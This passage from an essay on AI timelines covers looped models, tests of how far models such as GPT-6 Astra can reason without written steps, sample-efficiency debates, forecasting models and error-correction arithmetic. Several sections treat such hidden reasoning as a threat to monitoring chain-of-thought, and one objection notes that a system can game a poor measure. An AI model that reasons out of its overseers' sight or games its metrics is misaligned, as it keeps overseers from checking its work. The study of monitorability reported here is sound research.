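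OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied on X that the "depth of the computation graph" of the company's current leading models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. OpenAI researchers said they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Pachocki attributed the general decline in monitorability to causes other than the architecture.

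If Pachocki was measuring depth as Redwood does, Astra's depth is ordinary. Running 32 layers twice gives the same depth as running 64 layers once. The September essay gives three or four as a guess for the number of loops Astra uses, but OpenAI hasn't published the number.

He gave no absolute figure and didn't explain how he counted, or whether he meant the depth for one token or for a whole response. "Within a factor of two" also allows for a large jump between recent models. If GPT-5.6 Sol had half of GPT-4's depth and Astra had twice GPT-4's depth, Astra would be four times as deep as Sol. Sheffield and colleagues think a two- or threefold increase over OpenAI's earlier models is possible.

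Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on Redwood's measure, raised another problem. The statement would be true even if Astra had a "dial" for the number of loops that OpenAI had set low and could easily turn up. Geiping and colleagues' model shows that such a dial can exist, since users can run it with up to 64 loops. Some evidence suggests that developers wouldn't want to turn it up very far. An AI-written literature summary in the September essay lists later and larger looped models that used fewer loops. Ouro used four, and Loopie, the largest at 20 billion parameters, used two.

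### What models can do without writing steps

Greenblatt had tested hidden reasoning more directly in December 2025. He gave models 907 competition mathematics problems, most of them easy, and made them answer immediately, without writing out any working. The prompt included ten example problems, each followed immediately by its answer, and the model's own reply began with the word "Answer". He estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could solve about half of the problems that take a person about 3.5 minutes.

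The human solving times in this estimate are Opus 4.5's own estimates of how long each problem would take a typical entrant in the AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students. No people were timed. The model may also have seen some of the problems in training. Greenblatt had rejected several better-known collections because Opus 4.5 solved 80% to 90% of their problems regardless of difficulty, a sign that it had memorised the answers. On the problems he kept, its success rate fell steadily as difficulty rose.

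He also found that meaningless text could help. When the prompt included the numbers from 1 to 300 between the problem and the answer, Opus 4.5's score rose from 45% to 51%. Rows of dots and filler text in mock Latin worked about as well, and so did repeating the problem five times. Models from before 2024 had not benefited from filler unless they were specially trained for it.

The likely explanation is that a transformer processes all the tokens in its prompt in parallel, and each extra token lets it do more computation. Filler tokens hardly change the serial depth, so if this explanation is right, more parallel computation alone can make a model better at answering without written steps.

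A commenter proposed instead that the extra text only signals to the model that it should answer correctly. Greenblatt found that the presence of filler made a difference but that changing the description of its purpose made almost none. This is evidence against the commenter's explanation, though it doesn't show what the model does with the extra tokens. The model might, for example, try several methods at once. The benefit might also be limited to arithmetic, which these problems involve a lot of.

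Rohan Subramani tested Astra with a different kind of question, a chain of facts in which the answer to each part is needed for the next. The answer to one is a chemical element. To reach it, the model has to identify the airport that serves a certain capital, recall the inventor the airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and find the element with that atomic number. Subramani made this harder by describing the capital less directly. He told both models to answer immediately and checked that they had used no reasoning tokens.

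| What the question names | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| The capital | 100% | 30% |
| The river it stands on | 70% | 0% |
| Another city on that river | 62% | 4% |
| A famous person born in that other city | 20% | 0% |

Across 24 questions, Astra never did worse than Sol. Subramani estimates that Sol can handle at most two or three linked steps and Astra four or five when some of the facts are fairly obscure. Both models failed completely at decoding a message from an example of the code. People who know the facts can answer the chained questions in under two minutes, so Astra's hidden reasoning still has narrow limits.

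Subramani's study is small and informal. He asked each question only 20 or 50 times, so the difference between 70% and 62% could easily be chance. A model may also skip steps. Few airports are named after inventors, for example, so it might guess the inventor without working out the capital. But Astra's score fell as the description became less direct, which would be surprising if it were guessing from the last part of the question. Subramani invented many of the questions himself, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the result.

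Another independent test used randomly generated chains of arithmetic, in which each step changed one of four variables. The longest chains that Astra could solve at least half the time were about four times as long as Sol's and seven times as long as GPT-4's. The tester then found that Astra could predict the results of some long chains without doing every step. Every model scored lower on new versions with operations that made this harder, but Astra still led the others by roughly a factor of three.

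Even the new versions don't test only depth. One consisted entirely of swaps between variables, which a model can combine in parallel, just as it can with the shuffled cups.

### Why performance can rise faster than depth

Astra's lead over Sol could in principle come from depth alone, because Pachocki's statement allows for a fourfold difference in depth between them. But if he was counting the depth of a whole response, Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4, and depth alone can't explain why it handled chains at least three times as long as GPT-4 did.

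A likely reason is that depth limits the length of a calculation but doesn't determine how much a model gets done within that limit. Suppose a model has 100 layers and needs 20 of them to look up a fact and use it. It can complete five linked steps. If better training reduces this to ten layers per step, it can complete ten steps with the same 100 layers.

Models can also become more reliable at each step. If a model gets each step right 80% of the time and one error spoils the answer, it has about a 50% chance of completing a chain of three steps. At 95% per step, it has about the same chance of completing 13 or 14 steps. This improvement alone would make the chains more than four times as long, provided the model has enough layers for them. Subramani reports that OpenAI attributed Astra's gains to greater intelligence rather than recurrence. He doesn't consider this an explanation, since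 some specific mechanism must allow the extra steps. Higher reliability could be part of that mechanism.

He thinks looping itself may be another part. An ordinary model might store the fact about the airport in layer 20 but not identify which capital the question refers to until layer 40. By then it has passed layer 20, so it can't use the fact unless another copy is stored in a later layer. A looped model runs the same layers again and can look the fact up on the next loop. At equal depth, it might follow longer chains of facts than an ordinary model.

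However, a model that runs 32 layers twice has half as many different layers as a 64-layer model, so it can represent fewer kinds of calculation. The September essay's author guesses that this would make the looped model slightly easier to monitor. To find out which effect is larger, researchers could train looped and ordinary models of equal depth on the same data and give both the same chained questions.

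The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving doubts that limits on depth are useful at the levels people are discussing. The September essay quotes him as saying that, according to the complexity theorists he consulted, a limit has to be very low to rule out much, and one in the hundreds would already be too high. This fits the test results, since models can learn to do much more even when their depth hardly changes.

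## From slow learning to a forecast

Limits on serial depth may rule out very little, but slow learning looks like a more serious obstacle. Nearly everyone in the debate accepts that current models need far more data than people do to learn at least some skills, but they disagree about whether this will delay human-level AI.

### The argument for long timelines

The argument has four premises:

1. Human-level AI has to learn new things about as efficiently as people do.
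2. Current AI systems are far less sample-efficient than people.
3. The gap isn't closing quickly.
4. Closing it will take ideas that nobody has yet, because more data and larger models won't be enough.

If all four are true, human-level AI won't be built until researchers find the missing ideas. A forecaster who predicts a long timeline must also assume that those ideas will come slowly.

Yarrow Bouchard gave the most confident version of the argument in *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025), putting the chance of success by the end of 2032 at less than 0.1%. Bouchard defines general intelligence to include fast learning, which makes the first premise true by definition. The main evidence for the second premise is AlphaStar, which by Bouchard's account played against itself for 60,000 years to reach the top league of StarCraft II. A person who played 16 hours a day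 from birth to the age of 35, a deliberate overestimate, would have about 23 years of practice. AlphaStar's 60,000 years is more than 2,500 times as much, and the lower figure of 13,300 years of self-play is nearly 600 times as much.

Bouchard adds that people can adapt their skills when conditions change. The best players could play AlphaStar repeatedly and look for its weaknesses, while its weights stayed the same. So AlphaStar might win a best-of-five match, but Bouchard expects it would lose a best-of-100 match played over a month.

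For the fourth premise, Bouchard cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that scaling up reinforcement learning by as much again as companies already have would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. Some skills also have barely any data to learn from. Therapists, for example, rarely record their sessions because of privacy concerns.

Bouchard also wrote that no language model had produced a correct new idea in any academic field. That is no longer true. In autumn 2026 an AI system took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. But a mathematician can check a proof, and most jobs don't offer such clear feedback.

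*The data black hole at the center of AI*, which Patel published in June 2026, gives a more cautious version of the argument. Patel argued that the gap was huge, that developers had made no clear progress on it, and that larger models couldn't close it. He inferred the lack of progress partly from how quickly rivals catch up, since Epoch AI had found that open models were only about four months behind the best closed ones. Rivals can train on a model's public answers but can't see how the company trained it, so Patel concluded that data drives most progress. This is fairly weak evidence, because methods also spread through papers and staff who change jobs.

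*Do confident short timelines make sense?* is a 2025 debate between two AI safety researchers, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski. Benson-Tilsen thinks general intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas. In his view, evolution found them through an enormous search, people have found few of them, and poor sample efficiency is one sign that current systems lack the rest. He gave the AI companies' existing work less than a 4% chance of producing human-level AI by 2030. Demski put the chance of human-level AI by then at about 60%.

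Benson-Tilsen also thinks people noticed that language models were surprisingly capable but failed to conclude from their success that tasks such as fluent conversation need less general intelligence than people had assumed.

### Whether human-level AI has to learn like a person

Patel himself gave two replies to the first premise. The first is that AI companies can spread the cost of training across many copies. He imagines a person who had to read every public program on GitHub to become a competent programmer. Nobody would pay for that education, because the person would finish it old and could work on only one project at a time, whereas a model can work on any number of projects. If a company spends $100 million to teach a model a skill and customers use the skill a billion times, the training costs ten cents per use.

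Copies can also pool their experience. Suppose a person becomes good at a job after 100 hours, and an AI system needs 1,000 times as much, or 100,000 hours. If 10,000 copies do the job at once and the developer trains the system on all their work, they collect that much experience in ten hours. This works for jobs that many customers need done in roughly the same way. It doesn't help an AI video editor learn what one employer likes, because only one copy is working for that employer.

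Patel's other reply is that much office work consists of common tasks that companies can train models on in advance. He took the AI companies' rapidly growing revenue as a sign that such training is very valuable even without human-like learning. But jobs differ in how often they involve something new. Patel thought software engineers face something new every day, and in June he was willing to bet that demand for human software engineers would be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

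In an earlier essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he estimated that less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear if AI progress stopped at that point. Ryan Greenblatt replied in a comment that AI would probably overcome its poor sample efficiency with tricks such as building practice environments for itself and using a lot of computation on each piece of feedback.

The strength of these replies depends on how human-level AI is defined. Advance training could cover most of the hours people work and still miss a long tail of rare tasks, each with too little data. A forecaster asking about economic impact can therefore drop the first premise fairly easily. One asking about nearly all mental work needs a further argument, usually that AI will fix its own learning problem.

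### Whether the gap is closing

Demski stopped believing that poor sample efficiency was a basic limit of current methods when he read about the BabyLM competition. Small models there had reached roughly the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, after training on about as much text as a child encounters. He expected large companies to borrow these methods when they ran short of data. Benson-Tilsen answered that GPT-2 was much worse than current models, so he didn't see the point. Later BabyLM results are consistent with both views, since the models came close to much larger ones on grammar but did badly on knowledge of the world.

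Demski also expected larger models to generalise better from the same data. Larger size probably helps, but the scaling laws limit how much data it can save.

*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, November 2026) describes a study in which Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the improvement in pretraining than better designs did. The data improved mainly through better filtering and better synthetic text. A model trained on well-filtered text may need fewer tokens to reach the same level, so a count of tokens would show an improvement even if the learning method had stayed the same.

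In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was unimpressed by most claims about the limits of current methods, because developers had overcome one supposed limit after another for ten years. But he found two supposed limits plausible, continual learning and data efficiency. He thought the human level might be only a few years away on both, but he also wouldn't have been very surprised to learn that all progress so far had covered a small fraction of the distance.

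Since then, leading models have learned the small games of ARC-AGI-3 in about as few moves as people need. The third premise now looks false for short problems with fixed rules. Nobody has a good measurement of whether it holds for skills that people build up over months.

The debate about the fourth premise is partly about how many ideas are missing. At a live discussion between Demski and Benson-Tilsen, an audience member compared AI development to whack-a-mole. Demski could suggest a fix for each weakness that Benson-Tilsen named, but there would always be more weaknesses that nobody had thought of. Demski replied that AI companies can work this way because they can try again after each failure. They had also made two major changes in method in four years, first by training models on human preferences and then by training them on problems with checkable answers. Benson-Tilsen answered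 that a company could fix weaknesses like this for years and still not have a creative AI system.

### Whether slow learners can do the research

The most important reply to the argument for long timelines is that, even if all four premises are true, an AI system that learns inefficiently might still be good enough at AI research to find the missing ideas, and then those ideas wouldn't come slowly.

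*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in April 2025, follows this path. AI systems begin 2027 about as data-efficient as they were in 2025. Thousands of copies then speed up research, and by October they have narrowed the human brain's advantage in compute efficiency to a factor of about 4,000. They become more data-efficient than humans around the end of the year.

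*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates how long it would take to get from a superhuman coder, which programs better than the best engineers at an AI company, to a superhuman AI researcher, which also does everything else in the job better. It gives a 30% chance that the gap between the two would be a scientific problem, and its first example is data-inefficient learning. Deciding which experiments are worth running may require learning from little data, even if programming them does not.

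Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that human researchers would need about five years to solve such a problem, with a range of 2 to 15. But they guessed that a superhuman coder would make research five times as fast, and a superhuman researcher 25 times as fast. At those speeds, five years of work takes between ten weeks and a year. They say that the forecast relies heavily on intuition. It also assumes that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, and they expected most obstacles to building the superhuman researcher to delay the coder too.

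Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* works through the same idea in more detail:

1. AI companies train models on the enormous amount of existing writing and code about AI, until the models alone make as much progress as the human researchers alone would. The models are still worse than people at learning from little data, but they are faster, more numerous and more knowledgeable.
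2. With both kinds of researcher at work, progress speeds up, and they find a learning algorithm at least as sample-efficient as a person.
3. AI systems use the new algorithm to learn other jobs. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their work for four months, the systems would have about 300 years of experience to learn from.

Forethought argues that a learning algorithm developed on computer tasks would also work in the rest of the economy, because learning algorithms transfer well even though trained networks don't. AlphaZero's algorithm learned both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess can't play Go. Researchers developed the transformer for text, and it also works for images, sound and robots.

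Forethought expects what it calls a paradigm tax. Models understand transformers well because people have written millions of tutorials, discussions and programs about them. If AI systems invent a replacement, the only writing about it at first will be a few AI-written papers, which won't be enough for a model that needs many examples. The systems might then be worse at research on their own inventions than on human ones. They could generate the missing examples, but this would take time and computation.

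Forethought argues that data problems would slow progress without stopping it from accelerating. If two stages of progress would have taken four months and one month, a 50% delay to each makes them six months and six weeks, so the second is still faster. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the total time, but thinks they could significantly delay the first step, because there is plenty of data on programming and very little showing how a good researcher chooses what to work on.

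A harder objection, from a reader of the article, is that good judgement about research goes out of date as a field changes, so researchers have to keep renewing it from a few recent results, which is itself sample-efficient learning. The reader therefore saw a good chance that self-accelerating progress would be difficult or impossible before AI reaches roughly human sample efficiency. Forethought suggests that people would keep doing the parts of research with little data while AI did the rest. This could speed up research a lot, but the human part would limit the pace.

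Bouchard makes the same objection more bluntly. He argues that research is one of the least predictable jobs, so a system that can't adapt to change from a small amount of data can't do it. Benson-Tilsen accepts that AI could speed up the search for the missing ideas, but doubts the speedup would be much more than a factor of two. He thinks most people never have such an idea, and that ten times as much free time wouldn't produce ten times as many. He also doesn't think the AI companies are looking for these ideas, in which case it wouldn't matter much how fast they work.

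Patel left this question open in June 2026 but had answered it by November. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he says he thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most, and will match or surpass the best experts in every field by 2030. He still doesn't think models learn like people, and still says that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor.

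His reason is that AI research resembles the mathematics that models have become good at. In both, a system can make progress by connecting known ideas and trying things persistently, as long as it can check the results. He thinks this kind of progress matters more in AI, where companies want methods that work and don't care much about new theory. His example is the transformer, introduced in 2017. Its main ingredient, attention, was already in use by then, and Sholto Douglas of Anthropic argues that researchers could have invented the whole design two years earlier.

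Patel also cites measurements from inside the companies. METR spent three months at Anthropic and concluded that its progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year before, mostly because of AI. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

Cindy Wu, a critic of the essay, objected that most of the difficulty lies in deciding what to measure. A system that optimises a poor measure can raise its score without becoming more capable. Patel replied that good measures exist, such as how quickly an AI system masters a video game it has never seen. ARC-AGI-3 measures something very close to this, and the leading models now do well on it even though they cannot learn most jobs as an employee does, which gives some support to Wu's objection.

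Nathan Lambert, who also works on training language models, has a similar doubt. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (October 2026), he agrees that models will be superhuman engineers within a few years, which will make experiments much easier. But he doesn't expect this to make the models very different in nature.

The measurements are hard to reconcile with the claim that slow learners can't do useful research, but they don't show AI finding a more sample-efficient way to learn. A company could double its speed by writing code faster, fixing failed experiments sooner and producing more training data, and Benson-Tilsen could still be right that this work won't produce the necessary ideas.

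### The same gap as a reason to expect sudden change

Steven Byrnes agrees with the sceptics that current models learn much less efficiently than the brain. Unlike most of them, he concludes that a far better learning algorithm must exist, because the brain is running one. In his view, somebody could discover it at any time. It could then improve very quickly, and it might not need an enormous data centre.

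In a comment on Patel's 2025 essay, Greenblatt estimates that a human brain does the equivalent of about 3 × 10^23 calculations in a lifetime. At the time, he expected training runs to reach 10^27 calculations soon, more than 3,000 times as many. With hardware for runs of that size, a company that found an algorithm as efficient as the brain, in both data and computation, could immediately give one model thousands of lifetimes of learning. Even if the algorithm needed 1,000 times as much computation as the brain, a single run would cover about three lifetimes.

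Greenblatt thinks an AI that matched human sample efficiency at a similar cost would be vastly superhuman almost immediately. He uses this to argue that AI will probably automate AI research before it reaches that point. The change would be more gradual if human-like learning turned out to need much more computation for each example.

Patel reached a similar conclusion in 2025. He argued that people can't merge what they have learned but copies of a model might be able to, so a system that learned on the job could soon know every job in the economy. He expected some warning, since companies release new methods quickly and the public would probably see an early, unreliable version first. Byrnes is less confident of such a warning, because the kind of algorithm he has in mind might look unimpressive until shortly before it became dangerous.

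So a large gap can support both a late date and a fast change. It gives little help in estimating the date, because nobody knows how to predict when someone will have an idea. If the missing idea has the same chance of arriving each year and the median wait is 30 years, it has about a 15% chance of arriving within seven years. Bouchard's figure of 0.1% in seven years would require a median wait of almost 5,000 years.

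Bouchard could answer that several discoveries have to happen in order, which makes human-level AI much less likely in the early years than in later ones. But Bouchard also writes that nobody has any idea when researchers will solve one of the main problems, learning from video. That uncertainty is a good reason to make a wide forecast like Benson-Tilsen's rather than a nearly certain one.

The yearly chance of reaching human-level AI may also fall. Patel pointed out in 2025 that companies had been increasing training compute more than fourfold a year and couldn't keep doing so beyond about 2030, because of limits on chips, power and money. Demski also expects progress to slow down if current methods haven't produced human-level AI by then, and he would take that failure as evidence that the methods were wrong.

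### Biological anchors

A numerical forecast has to turn all this into quantities. The best-known early attempt is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, on what she called biological anchors. Earlier forecasters had estimated how much calculation the brain does and predicted human-level AI for the year when computers could do as much. Cotra instead estimated how much calculation it would take to train a system comparable to the brain. In its main versions, the estimate has three factors:

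Training compute = calculation per second of experience × seconds per episode × number of episodes

An episode is the stretch of experience a learner needs before it finds out whether it did well. That is about a second for predicting the next word, but could be months for planning a research project. Cotra couldn't tell which was the right comparison, so she made separate estimates for short, medium and long episodes.

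Sample efficiency affects the forecast through the number of training episodes. Based on the behaviour of existing networks, Cotra assumed that this number grows roughly as the number of parameters to the power of 0.8. A model with ten times as many parameters needs about 6.3 times as many episodes. Each second of experience also takes about ten times as much calculation, so training takes about 63 times as much calculation in total.

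Episode length makes an even bigger difference. A model that needs a trillion episodes needs about 32,000 years of experience if each episode lasts a second, and 114 million years if each lasts an hour. With long episodes, the forecast implies a machine that learns far more slowly than any person. Cotra gave a weight of only 5% to the possibility that a machine could learn from about one human lifetime of experience.

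Her median date for transformative AI was about 2050. Transformative AI means AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution, which isn't quite the same as human-level AI. Later models kept her approach and added the effect of AI on AI research. One by Tom Davidson gave 2040 when he built it. According to the AI Futures Project, it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data, because computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than he assumed.

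### The AI Futures Project's models

By December 2025, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, thought that trends in AI performance were better evidence than comparisons with the brain. Its model works roughly like this:

1. It extends METR's trend in the length of programming tasks that AI can complete.
2. The forecaster chooses the task length at which AI could replace all of a company's programmers.
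3. The model converts this into an amount of "effective compute", which combines training compute with improvements in algorithms.
4. It projects how fast effective compute will grow, including the help that AI gives to researchers.
5. After programming, it estimates how quickly AI improves at research taste, which means choosing good experiments and learning from their results.

This model has no separate parameter for sample efficiency. It assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. If slow learning holds AI back, the model can reflect this only indirectly, for example through a slower trend in task length. Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, moved his own median from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because of possible data shortages and unnoticed mistakes in the model.

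Kokotajlo, who also works on the model, doubted that human-like data efficiency was necessary for AI to speed up research dramatically. A company could train on the experience of all its deployed agents, which might make up for how little each learned from its own. But he said that evidence on how steeply AI performance rises with time spent on a task, compared with human performance, could change his forecast a lot in either direction.

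The model's first stage depends heavily on the choice in step 2, and forecasters have little basis for that choice. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) added two other ways to set the target, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, which is how much faster programmers work with AI. Their preferred method extrapolates the growth of uplift minus one. If programmers go from 1.5 times their normal speed to 2 times, this quantity doubles from 0.5 to 1.

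The November update relied mainly on one new measurement. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it wouldn't have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. They then used several methods to predict when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

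| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| December model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Trend in how much faster staff say they work with AI | Mid-2028 |

None of these methods uses an estimate of sample efficiency. All the forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all mental tasks before 2028.

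This was a large change. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By November, the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up this large below 4%. Either the model was badly wrong about how much current AI can help with research, or METR's estimate is too high. A forecast based mainly on one rough estimate at one company could change again just as quickly.

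Other forecasters changed their forecasts less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and thinks some people are overreacting. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November episode of Patel's podcast, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that accelerating progress would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

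### How the size of the gap changes the date

A forecaster who doesn't expect AI to automate research could simply extrapolate the gap. If it shrinks by the same factor every year, then:

Years to close the gap = ln(gap) / ln(yearly improvement)

Suppose AI systems need 100,000 times as much data as people and the gap shrinks threefold a year. It would close after ln(100,000) / ln(3) = 11.5 / 1.10, or about 10.5 years. If the gap is only 100-fold, it would close after about 4.2 years.

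| Starting gap | Years at 1.5 times a year | Years at 3 times a year | Years at 16 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.4 | 4.2 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 17.0 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| 100,000 | 28.4 | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 34.1 | 12.6 | 5.0 |

Someone could defend any of the starting gaps in the table, from about 100 if sensory experience counts to about a million if only words do. Two forecasters could therefore agree on every fact and still differ by six years at the middle rate because they define the gap differently.

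The yearly rate is even less certain. The threefold figure is only an illustration, since nobody has measured a long-run trend. *EdgeBench*'s three-month doubling time would give a factor of 16 over a year, though that study counted hours rather than examples.

A forecaster also has to decide how much of the gap must close. Perhaps AI could do nearly all mental work while still needing 100 times as much data as people, because its copies share what they learn. In that case, a 100,000-fold gap has to shrink only 1,000-fold, which takes 6.3 years at the middle rate. A forecaster who started from a 100-fold gap would conclude that AI already learns efficiently enough and that something else is holding it back.

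Automated research would make the size of the starting gap matter much less. Suppose the gap shrinks threefold a year for two years, and then AI makes this research ten times as fast. A 100,000-fold gap would close after about 2.8 years in total and a 100-fold gap after about 2.2, so the difference between them would fall from more than six years to less than eight months. But if AI can't do this research until it learns about as efficiently as people, the speedup would come too late to change the dates in the table.

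## From serial reasoning to a forecast

In *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3* (Harth, 2025), Rafael Harth argued for a long timeline without relying on sample efficiency. He argued that the main obstacle is reasoning in which each step depends on the one before. Models had only just started to reason this way, and he thought human-level AI would need a very large number of such steps. He guessed that human-level AI was more than ten years away, perhaps 15.

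### Generating thoughts and assessing them

Harth divides intellectual work between two parts of the brain. A thought generator produces ideas unconsciously, and a thought assessor examines them deliberately, as when someone mulls over a plan and slowly realises it's bad. He thinks that language models went from worse than humans to better than them at generating thoughts within a few years, but that the models have no specialised part for assessing those thoughts. He compares the models to a clever, knowledgeable person who says the first thing that comes to mind.

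A chain of thought still lets a model reason in several steps, but a single uncaught mistake can ruin every step after it. Harth tested this with a puzzle about seven numbered cards in a circle. Four consecutive cards each have two neighbors with the same number, and the other three each have two neighbors with different numbers. The task is to find seven numbers that fit.

1. Suppose the four cards in a row are cards 2 to 5.
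2. Card 2 sits between cards 1 and 3, so those two match. In the same way, 2 matches 4, 3 matches 5, and 4 matches 6.
3. Cards 1, 3 and 5 therefore have one number, and cards 2, 4 and 6 have one number.
4. Card 7 sits between cards 6 and 1, which must differ, so these are two different numbers.
5. Card 6 sits between cards 5 and 7, and card 1 sits between cards 7 and 2. Card 7 must therefore differ from both numbers, and one solution is 0-1-0-1-0-1-2.

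In April 2023, GPT-4 guessed the answer to a puzzle immediately and got it wrong. After an update that June, it wrote out its reasoning and occasionally succeeded. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 and models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were checking their conclusions and trying again when they found a mistake. DeepSeek's ordinary model produced the key idea several times but submitted a wrong answer, while its reasoning model, R1, solved the puzzle. These results are weak evidence for a trend because they come from a few attempts at one puzzle.

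Harth put the newest models at about four consecutive reasoning steps, a number he admits he made up. He expected difficulty to grow exponentially with the length of an argument, because DeepSeek's R1 kept rechecking things it had already got right. Models might therefore learn to do one more step reliably "every N months", though he didn't give a value for N. A commenter had a simpler explanation for the rechecking, which was that R1's training didn't reward stopping early.

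The 15-year guess is an intuition about how hard the whole problem is, and it doesn't follow from this rate. Suppose human-level AI needs 1,000 steps, a figure Harth mentions when he imagines a sudden jump. Models that start at four steps and gain one every three months would take 249 years to get there. To do it in 15, they would have to gain more than five a month.

### Doublings and the single trick

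Ryan Greenblatt replied that progress looked much faster when measured by how long the same tasks take people. He estimated that models in early 2025 could do mathematics tasks that take people about 30 minutes and software tasks that take perhaps an hour, with both figures doubling every four to six months. He thought AI might be close to transforming the world when it reached 64 hours. Going from 30 minutes to 64 hours takes seven doublings, or 28 months at the faster rate and 42 months at the slower one. He expected it to take longer in practice, and his median estimate for reaching human-level AI in a strong sense was about seven years.

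Harth agreed that human time was the right scale but didn't expect regular doublings. He thought that the ability to generate thoughts might improve exponentially, but that performance also depended on the ability to assess them, which was improving more slowly. He accepted that task length might grow a little faster than the number of steps, because he thought people need more than twice as long for twice as many steps.

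He also considered that sequential reasoning might be a single trick, in which case models might go from four steps to 1,000 in two years. One commenter thought this was more likely. A model that can do three steps may only need to learn to organise its work and check it along the way to do 1,000. A company could train that skill by having a model attempt many problems and rewarding the ways of dividing them up that most often led to right answers.

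Harth and the commenter disagreed partly about the brain. Harth thinks it has a lot of specialised machinery for assessing thoughts, so an artificial assessor would be hard to build. The commenter doubted that such machinery exists. Harth conceded that he had given little evidence for his view. He expected the next two or three years to mostly settle whether the single-trick view was right.

### What errors do to a long chain

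If each step has a probability p of being right, and any error spoils the answer, a chain of n steps succeeds with probability p^n. The chance of success falls to one half when:

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

This gives about 69 steps at 99% reliability per step and about 693 at 99.9%. When errors are rare, halving the error rate doubles the length of the chain.

If developers halve the error rate every six months, the chain doubles in length every six months, which is the kind of progress Greenblatt expected. The chain would grow by one step every few months only if reliability improved more and more slowly. Going from four steps to five means cutting the error rate by about a fifth, but going from 100 to 101 means cutting it by only 1%. Harth could answer that long arguments also contain harder steps, so the error rate would rise as the chain grew.

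Error detection changes these numbers greatly. Suppose a model checks each step right after finishing it, redoes any step where it finds a mistake, and never rejects a correct step.

| Steps right on each attempt | Errors caught | Steps completed with a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | none | 69 |
| 99% | 90% | about 690 |
| 99% | 99% | about 6,900 |
| 80% | none | 3 |
| 80% | 99.9% | about 2,800 |

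A model that gets a step wrong a fifth of the time but catches nearly all its mistakes can complete a chain 40 times as long as a 99% reliable model that never checks. The first model needs only about 25% more attempts than there are steps, plus the work of checking.

The timing of the checks matters too. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, a chain of 690 steps has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing no errors. A model that can check only the final answer will need about 1,000 complete attempts, or 700,000 steps. If it can check every step perfectly and redo the wrong ones, it will need about 697 steps. Making the chain 69 steps longer doubles the number of complete attempts in the first case, but adds only about 70 steps in the second. One would therefore expect Harth's exponential growth in difficulty when nobody can tell whether the reasoning is right until the end.

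This makes the length of a chain a poor guide to its difficulty. A 10,000-step proof may be easier for a model than a five-step business decision if a program can check each line of the proof but the results of the decision take a year to arrive. The table also assumes that errors are independent. A model that has misunderstood its task will probably misunderstand it again when checking its work, so its chance of catching that error may be close to zero.

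### How the forecasts have held up

The clearest test of long, checkable reasoning came in September 2026. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote a complete proof of the theorem in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The proof took 11 days and has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Without checking, if each intermediate theorem had an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all were right would be less than one in 10^128.

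The 29,500 theorems don't form a single chain, since many of them don't depend on each other and dozens of agents worked on them at once. *Prove2Me* (2026), by DAPLab, the Columbia University group whose software the agents used, reports that earlier attempts failed because agents lost track of what depended on what and repeated each other's work. The software gave the agents a shared map of the dependencies.

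Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is what the mathematician meant. So the agents also checked one another's statements, according to Anthropic's technical report. The only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

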